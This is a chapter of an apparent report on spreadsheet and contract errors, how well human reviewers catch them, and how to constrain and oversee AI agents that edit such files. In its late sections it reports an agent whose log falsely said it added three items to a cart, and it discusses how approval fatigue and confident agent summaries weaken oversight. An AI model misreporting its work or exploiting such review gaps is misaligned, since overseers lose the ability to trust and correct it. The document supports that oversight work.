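A formula's stored result can go stale when a script changes one of its inputs by editing the workbook's XML directly. A missing result is easier to notice than a stale one. An agent in *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn reusable skills, realised that formulas can lack stored results and checked that each formula it wrote had one. It also damaged the workbook by editing the XML and had to start again from the original.

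### What happens when people insert, sort and move rows

Several of these errors can arise without anyone editing a formula. Coblenz and colleagues asked five graduate students what happens to a sum when someone inserts a row directly above its range. None knew that the range moves down one row and leaves the new row out.

The main experiment had 25 participants aged 18 to 27, who worked on tasks based on real spreadsheets, such as adding students to a gradebook and sorting them by surname. Twelve used Google Sheets and 13 used Kale, a prototype spreadsheet that the researchers built to prevent such errors. The table shows how many people left the expected kind of error in their final sheet. It excludes those who did not reach the step or whose other mistakes kept them from encountering the problem.

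| Change to the sheet | Google Sheets | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rows at the top and bottom of a list | 7 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
| Adding a column that an average should include | 10 of 12 | 11 of 13 |
| Adding students whom an average should include | 5 of 10 | 0 of 13 |
| Sorting rows when an average covers only one class | 5 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Sorting rows when a formula uses named cells | 7 of 9 | 0 of 13 |
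| Moving the first and last rows of a range | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Copying a formula that uses a fixed value | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

Kale prevents many of these errors by restricting what a formula can refer to. A reference can cover a cell, a whole row or a whole column, but not a block such as `B2:B7`, so a sum over a column includes any row added later. Kale also gives each row a permanent identifier, so an absolute reference follows its row when someone sorts the table, and names move with their cells.

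Kale's design did not help when an average covered only part of a row. Users had to list the cells one by one, and 11 of 13 did not notice that the new column was missing from the average. The design also introduced a new error. Two participants who were asked to swap the pay figures of two jobs swapped the job titles instead and then moved the rows. Kale's references followed the moved rows, so the average still used the old figures.

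In Google Sheets, nobody who ran into the problem with named cells managed to fix it. Two people avoided it by typing the scores into the formula as numbers. Their answers were correct for the time being, so typing them in counts as a qualitative error in Panko and Halverson's terms.

For every change except copying, between 30% and 83% of Google Sheets users fell into a trap that Coblenz and colleagues had set. The researchers compare these rates with the usual estimate that people make errors in 1% to 5% of cells, which is misleading because their rates are shares of people, not cells, and the traps were deliberate. They acknowledge that nobody knows how often these situations arise in real work. Kale's users also got more formulas right overall, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

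The participants were not allowed to use AI tools, so the study provides no direct evidence about agents. An agent that uses Excel or Google Sheets commands should face the same risks, because the program determines how references change.

### Which errors agents share with people

The strongest agents seem to make more mistakes in deciding what to calculate than in building the sheet. *MBABench-2.0* sorts wrong final results by cause. Among 12 agents based on Claude and GPT models, 85% of the erroneous attempts came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgment, and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the workbook. For eight agents based on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the figures were 52% and 47%. In one building mistake, similar to a range that stops short, an agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46, omitting the last one. All these agents were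 creating new workbooks, so the proportions may differ when an agent edits an existing one.

Both agents and people replace formulas with constants, get signs wrong and refer to the wrong rows. References that a script fails to update and formulas saved without their results are probably more typical of agents, since a person working in Excel can let the program update references and store results. This is an inference from how the tools work, because no study has compared agents' errors with people's. People probably mistype digits more often than agents.

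Thorne and Collins also expect AI to make fewer small slips, but they warn that it can repeat a wrong formula everywhere that formula is used. If they are right, agents' errors could be harder to find. People often spot a bad formula because it differs from its neighbours, and it won't differ if an agent has filled the entire column with the same mistake.

### What public failures add

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) has collected public reports of spreadsheet disasters for two decades. Thorne and Collins removed duplicates and doubtful cases, which left 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026. They had ChatGPT suggest broad groups, then reviewed the cases by hand and settled on twelve categories, with each incident in exactly one.

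Ordinary mistakes make up most of the collection. Formulas and logic account for 35 incidents, data entry for 19, and data handling, such as copying and sorting, for 17. These 71 cases are spread over the whole period. Only two incidents involve broken or incorrect links.

Incidents involving hidden or embedded data show the clearest rise, from 4 of the 79 incidents up to 2019 to 8 of the 42 since then. Most of these are leaks rather than wrong calculations. In the worst, in 2022, hidden rows in a spreadsheet from Britain's Ministry of Defence exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. The numbers are small, and part of the rise may reflect more reporting of data breaches. A reviewer could make the sender's mistake of taking the visible sheet for the whole file.

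JPMorgan's 2012 risk model shows how much a single category can leave out. The model divided by the sum of some numbers when it should have divided by their average. With two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that mistake halves the result:

$$\frac{x}{a+b} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{x}{(a+b)/2}$$

A risk estimate that is half what it should be can still look normal. Thorne and Collins class the case as a formula error, but they also cite the bank's own inquiry, which found that the bank had approved the model under pressure, maintained it by manual copying and pasting, and given it too few resources. These findings support the claim that the error made the risk look smaller in a process that had other serious weaknesses. Coblenz and colleagues go further than the findings support when they blame the spreadsheet error for the bank's $6.2 billion loss.

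Errors of the same kind can do very different amounts of damage. A £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, an already fragile British drinks company. After a similar mistake in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, officials discovered about $330,000 of unexpected revenue.

The collection cannot show how common each kind of error is, because it includes an incident only if someone found the error, traced it to a spreadsheet and made it public. Audits of ordinary workbooks also include only the errors that the auditors found, but those errors tend to be less severe. Powell and colleagues could calculate a percentage effect for 66 of the errors that changed a result, and 47 of those changed it by less than 10%, although the largest error in their sample exceeded $100 million.

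## How many errors human reviewers find

People who inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell, knowing that it may be wrong, find about 60% of its errors on average. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) bases this figure on nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one of those experiments, some errors were each found by fewer than one reviewer in ten. A careful reading by one person is therefore weak protection against silent changes of meaning.

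### The inspection experiments

Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know how many errors a sheet contains, so most plant the errors themselves. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave 30 certified accountants and 30 MBA students six small sheets, each with up to two planted errors. The researchers considered these errors simple and conspicuous, but participants missed almost half.

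A follow-up, *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), tested whether the way a sheet is presented affects how many errors people find. In it, 113 MBA students searched a one-page sheet for eight errors. Some worked on paper and others on a screen, and only some could see the formulas. Students with paper copies found more errors but took longer. Those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. This is discouraging because many silent changes are visible only in a formula. Displaying the formula probably helps only a reader who also works out what it should be.

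In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a sheet with eight errors, first alone and then in groups of three, and tried to keep them from rushing. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) compared 13 professionals, most of them accountants, with 34 accounting and finance students. Their workbook contained 42 errors across three sheets, which covered payroll, office expenses and five-year projections. Participants had to correct the errors they found, while a program recorded which cells they selected and for how long.

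Planted errors may not resemble the ones people make by accident, so Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 mistakes while building a projected income statement. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found about the same share of errors as people find in spreadsheets with planted errors, so the use of planted errors does not explain the low detection rates. Two auditing programs did far worse on the same spreadsheets.

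Aurigemma and Panko also report the results of a 2004 thesis by Warren Anderson, whose 65 participants had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average. Anderson's rate is the lowest of the group:

| Study | Reviewers working alone | Errors in the material | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 60 accountants and MBA students | Up to 2 in each of 6 sheets | About 55% |
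| Galletta and colleagues, 1996 | 113 MBA students | 8 on one page | About 50% |
| Panko, 1999 | 60 students | 8 in one sheet | 63% |
| Anderson, 2004 | 65 experienced users | 15 in one workbook | 37% |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 13 professionals | 42 in three sheets | 72% (corrected) |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 34 students | The same 42 | 58% (corrected) |
| Aurigemma and Panko, 2010 | Students, one sheet each | 97 unplanned errors in 44 sheets | 56% |

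How many errors reviewers find depends partly on what they think they are looking for. Four of the 42 errors in Bishop and McDaid's workbook were clerical, such as misspellings. The professionals corrected only 17% of these, and most thought such errors irrelevant. Excluding clerical errors, the professionals' score would be 77%. In an earlier experiment with an almost identical workbook, Howe and Simkin told students that it might contain spelling mistakes, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors.

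A list of things to look for can also draw attention away from other errors. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes an online test in which Purser and Chadwick had people inspect for errors twice and taught them a classification of errors in between. In the second round, they found more of the risky practices that had not yet made a number wrong, but fewer of the numbers that were already wrong.

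### Which errors reviewers miss

Anderson's results by type of error range from 2% to 58%. These are some of them:

| Seeded error | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| A formula contains 25 instead of C25 | 55% |
| A range is incomplete | 52% |
| A formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Someone mistyped a number in the data | 32% |
| A number is stored as text | 15% |
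| A lookup formula is wrong | 6% |
| A date calculation has a year-2000 fault | 2% |

Most of these errors could easily result from an agent's edit. Almost half of these experienced users missed a formula that contained the number 25 instead of a reference to cell C25. This error is a small-scale version of an overwritten formula.

Reviewers are generally worse at finding planning errors, where the author had the wrong idea, than execution errors, where the author had the right idea but entered it incorrectly. In Aurigemma and Panko's study, which uses these terms, reviewers found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the execution errors. An execution error often leaves a visible inconsistency, such as one formula that differs from its neighbours. A planning error can produce a block of consistent formulas, so a reviewer has to know what the sheet should calculate to notice it.

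Omissions can be even harder to find. In an experiment that Panko describes, students modelled a construction job in which crews of two worked three eight-hour days, or 48 hours of labour. Many students forgot one of the three numbers. A formula that multiplies three days by eight hours gives 24, and nothing in it shows that the second worker is missing.

*Thinking is Bad* gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips, 40% to 60% for faulty formulas and about zero for errors in the overall model, including omissions. Anderson's results do not fit this ranking well. Only 32% of the participants found a mistyped number, and the omitted variable was the easiest error to find. This was probably because the variable still appeared elsewhere on the sheet, so a reader could notice that the formula did not use it. A reader has no such clue when an item is missing entirely.

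This is why the baseline is so valuable to someone reviewing an agent's edit. A reviewer who compares the new payment clause with the old one can see that the invoice condition described earlier was deleted.

### What experience and time change

Experience in a spreadsheet's subject helps reviewers more reliably than experience with spreadsheets does. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, accountants found more accounting errors than students did. Spreadsheet experts were faster than novices but no better at finding faulty formulas.

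Bishop and McDaid, by contrast, found that professionals corrected more formula errors than students, 79% compared with 63%, and took less time, averaging 28 minutes compared with 36. They suggest that the earlier study measured expertise poorly because it relied on people's own descriptions of their skill. But their study had only 13 professionals, who received the workbook by email and had no time limit, while the students worked in a one-hour class. The professionals' advantage is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

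The professionals also did worse than the students on one of the easier formulas. According to a note on the sheet, it was supposed to give a warning when expenses exceeded 70,000, but it contained 7,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, against 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell exactly twice, and none fixed it on the second visit. Bishop and McDaid suspect that the professionals understood the logic at once and did not read the number closely.

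Another formula referred to the wrong cell on a different sheet and wrongly multiplied the result by four. Five of the 13 professionals repaired it correctly. Six more noticed an error but repaired it incorrectly, and four of those six corrected the reference but left the multiplication in place. A reviewer who fixes an agent's mistake by hand should therefore have the repair checked too.

Participants who looked at more cells corrected more errors. The number of cells a participant viewed for more than 0.3 seconds accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of errors corrected. This does not prove that looking at more cells helps, since the more capable participants may also have been more thorough.

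Panko reports that when programmers inspect code, error detection falls sharply if a session lasts longer than about an hour or covers more than about 100 lines an hour. Nobody has established the equivalent limits for spreadsheets. If checking a changed cell took as long as checking a line of code, the 594 changes in an average *SpreadsheetBench 2* task would take six one-hour sessions. Aurigemma and Panko cite 25 to 75 hours for a professional review of a moderately sized spreadsheet at the Amsterdam office of PricewaterhouseCoopers.

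Reviewers cannot rely on their sense of when they have done enough. The students who inspected spreadsheets alone in Panko's 1999 experiment were overconfident, and so are people who build spreadsheets. Panko describes a group of developers whose median estimate of the chance that they had made an error was 10%, but 86% of them had made one.

### How common errors are before an agent touches the file

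The cell error rate is the share of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an error. Panko puts the average at 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. Estimates for spreadsheets in actual use differ widely. An often-cited figure from Panko's earlier work is 5.2%, while Powell and colleagues found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells in 50 workbooks from various organisations.

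Much of the gap comes from a report by Lawrence and Lee on models for financing large projects, which supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind the 5.2% average. Powell and colleagues point out in their review that Lawrence and Lee reported "issues" raised by auditors, not errors. The auditors raised issues about 6.9% of the distinct formulas in the first version they received, and the developers then revised each model six times on average before it was finished. The other 13 spreadsheets have an average cell error rate of 1.3%, which is within the range that Powell and colleagues found.

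The studies also count different things. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) notes that one of the rates behind the 5.2% covers only high-risk formulas, whereas Powell and colleagues counted all formula cells. Their upper figure, 1.79% of 270,722 formulas, includes poor practices such as typing a correct number into a formula. Counting only wrong results lowers it to 0.87%.

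The 0.87% figure is probably too low. The auditors could not speak to the people who had built these 50 workbooks, and they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong. Panko objects that they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each workbook. The workbooks averaged about 5,400 formulas, though many were copies. The inspection experiments also suggest that auditors miss many errors.

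An error rate of 1% to 3% is therefore a reasonable working assumption for workbooks in use, though rates vary widely between organisations. In their later study of 25 workbooks, Powell and colleagues found no errors in nine, five of which came from one small consulting company. Two workbooks from another organisation had 22 and 44 errors.

Even the lowest estimate matters when a result depends on many formulas. If 100 formulas feed a total and each has an independent 0.87% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

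$$1-(1-0.0087)^{100} \approx 0.58$$

At an error rate of 5.2%, the chance of at least one error would be over 99%. Errors cluster, so some workbooks are more likely to be clean than this calculation suggests. But a person who finds a wrong formula in an edited workbook should check the baseline before blaming the agent, because the error may have been there for years.

### How far the results apply to agents' edits

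The participants in these experiments inspected spreadsheets that people had written and had no earlier approved version for comparison. Someone reviewing an agent's edit usually has one, and should find more errors by using it. The comparison helps most with overwritten formulas and deleted passages. It helps less when the agent adds a new block of formulas based on a misunderstanding, because the earlier version contains nothing to compare it with.

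Such misunderstandings may be common. Most of the failures of Claude and GPT agents in *MBABench-2.0* came from misreading or poor judgment. These failures resemble the planning errors that Aurigemma and Panko's reviewers found less than half the time.

The experiments also put many errors in a small space, such as eight on one page, and the participants' only job was to look for them. An agent's errors can be much sparser. A reviewer who has approved several good files in a row may read the next one less closely, and an agent's confident summary of its own work could have the same effect, though both of these effects are conjectures. Sabouri and colleagues studied people who supervised a spreadsheet agent while it worked, which is a different task from judging a finished file.

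For contracts the evidence is more indirect. According to *Thinking is Bad*, proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of spelling errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". When an agent changes "shall" to "may" in a contract, the result is also a real word and the sentence is still grammatical, so a reader has to understand the obligation to notice the change.

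So 60% is a sensible figure for planning a review, but nobody should treat it as the measured detection rate for agents' edits.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an edited workbook contains five errors and a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all five is:

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08$$

In other words, the reviewer will miss at least one error in 92% of such files. If a second person reviews the same file and that person's misses are independent of the first reviewer's, an error survives only when both miss it. The detection rate rises to 84%, and the chance of finding all five rises to about 42%:

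$$1-0.4^2 = 0.84 \qquad 0.84^5 \approx 0.42$$

Real teams do not gain this much. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, cites an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which people inspected software alone and in threes. Bishop and McDaid estimated what trios would achieve by combining the results of every possible set of three students from their experiment. Together with Panko's 1999 experiment, that gives three comparisons of actual results with what independent misses would produce:

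| Reviewers | One person | Three people, if misses were independent | Three people, actual or combined results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko's students | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Bishop and McDaid's students | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono's software inspectors | 23% | 54% | 44% |

A second reviewer adds less than expected, mainly because some errors are hard for everyone. If half the errors in a file are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, one reviewer finds 60% on average. Two reviewers find 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, for an average of 75%. They would find 84% if every error had a 60% chance of detection. In a file with five errors, each equally likely to be easy or hard, the chance that two reviewers find them all is 24% instead of 42%. A third reviewer raises the average to 83%, close to what teams of three achieved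 in Panko's experiment.

Bishop and McDaid's combined results show that reviewers can miss the same errors even when they don't confer. Two colleagues with the same training may share a mistaken belief about how a contract or a tax works. If both read the agent's explanation before they open the file, they may also accept the same wrong assumption from it. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a tax specialist working alongside the person who maintains the workbook, should therefore find more of the errors the first reviewer missed than one with the same background would.

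Reviewers may not need to meet. When Panko's students met in groups after inspecting alone, they found no new errors, and one group dropped an error that a member had correctly identified. Groups did better than individuals only because they pooled their lists, and the gain was greatest for the errors that were hardest for individuals to find. Two people can therefore inspect the changes separately and merge their notes, which also keeps the first reviewer's opinion from influencing the second.

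### Why a small sample misses rare damage

Under time pressure, a reviewer may want to check a random tenth of the changes. Suppose an agent has changed 600 cells, three of them wrongly, and the reviewer opens 60 chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the three wrong cells is:

$$\frac{540}{600}\cdot\frac{539}{599}\cdot\frac{538}{598} \approx 0.73$$

The sample therefore includes at least one wrong cell only about 27% of the time. If the reviewer has a 60% chance of recognising each wrong cell in the sample, the probability of finding any error falls to about 17%. A 95% chance of including at least one wrong cell would require a sample of 379 cells, which would probably still miss at least one other wrong cell.

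Sampling works much better when errors are common. If 60 of the 600 cells were wrong, a sample of 60 would almost certainly contain several, and the reviewer could reject the file without reading further. Bradley and McDaid propose a method for deciding when to reject a file. It starts with an estimate of the error rate and updates it as the reviewer checks more formulas.

The same method shows that a sample with no errors is weak evidence that the unread cells are correct. If a reviewer starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then finds no errors in 60 cells, the updated estimate is 1 in 62, or about 1.6%. At that rate, the 540 unread cells would contain about nine errors. A reviewer with good reason to trust the agent could start from a lower estimate, but the confidence would then come mostly from the agent's past record.

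Copied formulas make errors harder to count. In the 50 workbooks that Powell and colleagues audited, an error affected about ten cells on average. Checking ten copies of one formula reveals much less than checking ten different formulas, so Bradley and McDaid count each block of copies once.

### How to divide the review time

A reviewer will miss some changes in the parts they read, and any in the parts they skip, so software should produce the list of changes. A program can compare every cell or passage with the baseline, including those on hidden sheets. The reviewer can then spend their time judging whether each change is right, which requires knowledge of the business or the contract.

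Grouping copied formulas makes the list of changes manageable. Suppose the 600 changed cells consist of 14 formulas that the agent copied down 40 rows each, plus 40 separate changes. Once software has confirmed that the copies are consistent, the reviewer has 54 items to read. At the rate recommended for code, this takes one session of less than an hour, and a second person has time to do the same. Grouping also works well for the repeated wrong formulas that Thorne and Collins expect from AI, because the reviewer reads each formula only once and can give it full attention.

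If the list is still too long, changes that feed important outputs, such as the price in an offer, the tax due or the cap on liability, should come first. Many errors never reach such a figure. Powell and colleagues found that errors often affected minor calculations or parts of a workbook that nobody used any more. But they also found workbooks with hundreds or thousands of final results and no obvious main one. In such a file, the person who uses the results has to say which ones matter before anyone can rank the changes.

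A formula's apparent complexity is a poor guide to where the errors are. Long formulas are more likely to be wrong, but Panko points out that a workbook may contain dozens of ordinary formulas for each obviously risky one, so most errors are probably in the ordinary ones. When deciding which formulas to check most carefully, their effect on important results, such as the final price, matters more than their length.

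Checking whether the totals seem reasonable is a good way to begin a review, because it is quick and may catch an absurd figure, but it is not enough on its own. Panko found no evidence that it catches the most serious errors, and cites research in which people were poor at recognising even large ones.

A list of changes also omits any edit that the agent failed to make. For example, WorkBuddy left the late flight marked as on time, and no comparison would have flagged that line because it was identical to the baseline. Before opening the list, the reviewer should therefore write down which figures, clauses and summaries the request ought to affect, then check that each one appears.

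## Fixing what the agent may change, and approving its steps

A list of the places a request should affect is most useful before the agent starts, because software can then block changes anywhere else, leaving less damage for a reviewer to find. A person can also approve the agent's steps as it works, but people who do this still miss many errors.

### Writing down the limits

The first thing to do is save a baseline where the agent cannot write to it. The person making the request should then note what the agent must change, what it may change and what has to survive, as Wu and Wu do in the task contracts behind their benchmark. Two more notes are useful: a limit on the number of changes, and the findings that will cause the reviewer to reject the file. For two requests from earlier examples, the notes might look like this:

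| Note | Workbook: raise the tax rate from 20% to 22% | Contract: shorten the payment deadline from 45 to 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Must change | The rate in its input cell, and any text that quotes it | The number of days in the payment clause and in the table that restates it |
| May change | Results that Excel recalculates from the rate | Nothing else |
| Must survive | Every formula, last year's rate, all hidden sheets | The invoice condition, in both places |
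| Limit | One input cell and two sentences | One number in each place |
| Reject if | A formula has changed or become a constant | The condition is missing, or a change is untracked |

In a workbook, the limit should count the typed inputs and distinct formulas the agent changes, not every cell whose result changes, because one new tax rate can alter hundreds of totals.

The contract notes would have exposed the missing invoice condition described earlier, but only because somebody thought to list it. A stricter rule is to keep everything in the clause unchanged except the words named in the request, which requires less foresight.

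It is best to settle the grounds for rejection in advance because people's standards shift once they see a result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people supervise an agent that carried out tasks in a web browser. Some changed their minds partway through about what counted as correct, and one noticed an error but decided it was acceptable. An exposed sheet doesn't justify rejection, because a reviewer can hide it again in seconds. A constant where a formula belongs is a better reason to send the file back, since mistakes cluster and the agent may have replaced other formulas too.

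For text, *FilingLoop* (2026), a benchmark in which agents revise company filings in response to comments, has a simple rule that anyone could adopt. For each edit, the agent submits the passage to be replaced and its replacement, and names the comment that the edit answers. The passage to be replaced must be quoted exactly, contain at least five words, and occur only once in the draft. If the software cannot apply an edit, it lists the edit with the reason, and the agent can try again with a longer quotation. The rule prevents an agent from changing the wrong one of two similar clauses. The agent can still drop a condition in the replacement, so the reviewer has to compare the two passages.

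### Scopes that are too wide or too narrow

A wide edit scope can allow harmful changes. If the scope for the new payment deadline is "the payment section", an agent can delete the invoice condition and still be within scope. A narrow scope can prevent the agent from making all the necessary changes. If it may change only the number in the payment clause, the table will still list 45 days, and the contract will contradict itself. The flight report described earlier ended up with the same kind of contradiction.

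People often don't know every place a change will affect when they request it. They can ask the agent to list those places before it edits anything, then add or remove items. If the agent later finds another passage that depends on the change, it should stop and ask. It should not be able to widen its own scope, because it could then authorize its own mistaken edits.

### How RevGuard enforces the limits

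RevGuard, the system built by Chen and colleagues, turns such notes into rules that software enforces. They call the set of rules an edit contract, although it has nothing to do with legal agreements. Formally, it has six parts:

$$C = (v, R, W, A, B, P)$$

Here $v$ is the version of the files that the agent started from, $R$ and $W$ are what it may read and write, $A$ is the set of files it may change, $B$ is the maximum number of lines it may change, and $P$ is the set of exact fragments that must remain.

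In one example, a user wants a new title for a paper written in LaTeX, a plain-text format for typesetting. The edit contract allows changes to one file, `main.tex`, and to no more than two lines. The line with the author's name and the labels of two sections must remain exactly as they are. An edit then goes through six steps:

1. A model reads the instruction and the files and proposes an edit contract.
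2. A second model, with its own separate prompt, reviews the proposal and returns a revised version.
3. Ordinary code combines the two versions according to fixed rules. It checks that every protected fragment really occurs in the file, and it keeps the first model's protections unless one of them would block the requested replacement.
4. The editing agent prepares its change in a staging area, apart from the shared files. From this point it cannot loosen the edit contract.
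5. The software previews the result and checks it against the edit contract. If it passes, the software computes an identifier from the starting version, the edit contract and the staged text.
6. The software saves the change to the shared files only if the identifier still matches.

If a colleague has edited the file or the staged text has changed since the preview, the identifier no longer matches and the software refuses to save, so a change made between the check and the save can't go unnoticed. The agent then has to start again from the current version or give up.

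A reviewer can follow much the same procedure by hand. The agent works on a copy, the reviewer compares the copy with the baseline and applies the rejection rules, and the copy replaces the original only if nobody has changed the original since the copy was made.

### What the RevGuard tests show

Chen and colleagues planted a fault in each task, such as the removal of a protected passage after the agent had prepared its edit. They ran 12 tasks with two editing models, three kinds of edit contract and two repeats, for 144 runs in total. No planted fault reached the saved files, and the agents made the requested change in 136 runs.

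They tried other methods on a different set of 30 tasks. One was Git, the standard software for combining changes that several people have made to the same files:

| Method | Successful runs | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replacing an exact passage, with no edit contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Merging with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Edit contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
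| Edit contract that a second model reviewed | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git's 123 faults in 180 runs should therefore be compared with the edit contracts' 0 in 180, not with the 0 in 144 from the main test. Git combined the changes without reporting a conflict in 176 of its runs. It handled all 36 runs where the only difficulty was that someone else had changed the file. Git checks whether two people's changes overlap and has no information about what the user allowed, so version control is enough to protect a colleague's simultaneous edits but not to enforce an edit scope.

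The comparison favours edit contracts because most of the planted faults broke the kinds of rules an edit contract contains, such as a limit on changed lines. It shows that the enforcement works, but not how much accidental damage the system would prevent in an office.

The benefit of the second model is also doubtful. It changed 42 of 48 proposals in the main test. Seven of the changed proposals then matched the permissions the task's author had intended, and the model never removed a protection that mattered. But the agents completed the edit in 46 of 48 runs both with and without the second model, and in the larger test they did worse with it.

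Some failures came from rules that were too tight. Agents succeeded in 44 of 48 runs under the strictest edit contracts, which the researchers wrote themselves, compared with 46 under contracts written by models. In another case, agents were told to replace the title "Dummy title", but the edit contract protected a longer fragment that included those words. One agent gave up, and another failed the task because it kept the old title in a comment to satisfy the rule.

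An edit can also obey every rule and still be wrong. One agent had to change the section heading "What is Deep Learning?" but instead changed the same words in a comment near the top of the file. The software accepted the edit because it affected only two lines and left every protected fragment intact. The rule in *FilingLoop* would have stopped this edit, because the phrase occurred twice.

All of these were small edits to LaTeX files, and the main test used only two document templates. Counting lines and matching exact fragments works well in plain text. For Excel and Word, the software would have to check cells, formulas, fields and tracked changes instead, and nobody has tested RevGuard on those formats. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a run with both models cost about 8 cents, including about 1 cent for writing and reviewing the edit contract.

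### Approving steps in a spreadsheet

A person who follows the agent's work can check whether it has chosen the right method, which written limits cannot show. Sabouri and colleagues built their Excel agent, Pista, for this purpose. It begins with a plan and an editable list of decisions, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps, and bundles minor operations so that the user isn't interrupted for each one.

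At each pause, Pista shows an explanation of the step, its formula, and the cells the formula reads and fills. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user sees a single formula instead of 500 highlighted results. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone or try another approach. A correction that affects later steps creates a new branch, and the user can switch back to the old one.

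Twelve graduate students and four finance professionals used both Pista and a baseline agent without these features, which made its changes directly and then summarised them. They did two short tasks adapted from SpreadsheetBench, each with five requirements. On average, they met 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% with the baseline. They found 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 with the baseline.

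The clearest difference was in how well people understood the agent's work. Afterwards, participants explained what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the steps, reasons, formulas and specific cells they mentioned. The average was 4.38 with Pista and 2.94 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015).

### Whether taking part beats reviewing afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that good oversight requires people to take part in the agent's decisions, not better ways of reviewing the finished file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. Pista's results are too weak to support the first, stronger conclusion. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the number of issues found, and their count includes issues that the tool pointed out. They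 also did not know how many errors each file contained, so they could not calculate a detection rate. Almost half the requirements remained unmet with either agent.

The study also did not compare Pista with a thorough review. Users of the plain agent received a summary, without a comparison with the baseline or a recalculation test. Several participants said Pista had shown them problems they would otherwise have missed. This is plausible, but a good list of changes might have shown them the same problems, since seeing one formula instead of 500 results can help a reviewer as much after the work as during it.

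Taking part in the agent's work can even make people less careful. One participant trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Another also trusted it more but still checked the work by hand. Only 6 of the 16 participants used the feature that displays the underlying formulas, the one most likely to reveal a bad reference.

A larger experiment shows how easily an active supervisor can miss a silent error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the available checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it and question the agent. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their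 confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

When participants fixed the defect, they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went into the repair. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. The person who approves the steps should therefore know the subject, whether or not they have experience with AI agents.

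The order of the tasks also seemed to matter. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that the caution prompted by an obvious failure fades quickly. In step approval most steps are correct, so reviewers' attention could fade in the same way well before they reach an incorrect one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness, because people get used to confirmation prompts and start approving actions without examining them.

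Better displays of an agent's steps have not solved the problem. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge finished answers from a web agent, half of which were wrong. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the relevant step. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary display, a difference of two answers out of 48. They also spotted errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. Some justified a wrong judgment by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

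These participants reviewed completed work, whereas in the same researchers' first study, people supervised the agent live, could take over at any time and had to approve irreversible actions. Even so, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 price comparisons were wrong. The participants in that study were handling three tasks at once, which is hard but probably realistic. One of them read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Approving a step based on its description therefore doesn't replace checking the file.

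### Tools and questions that help people check

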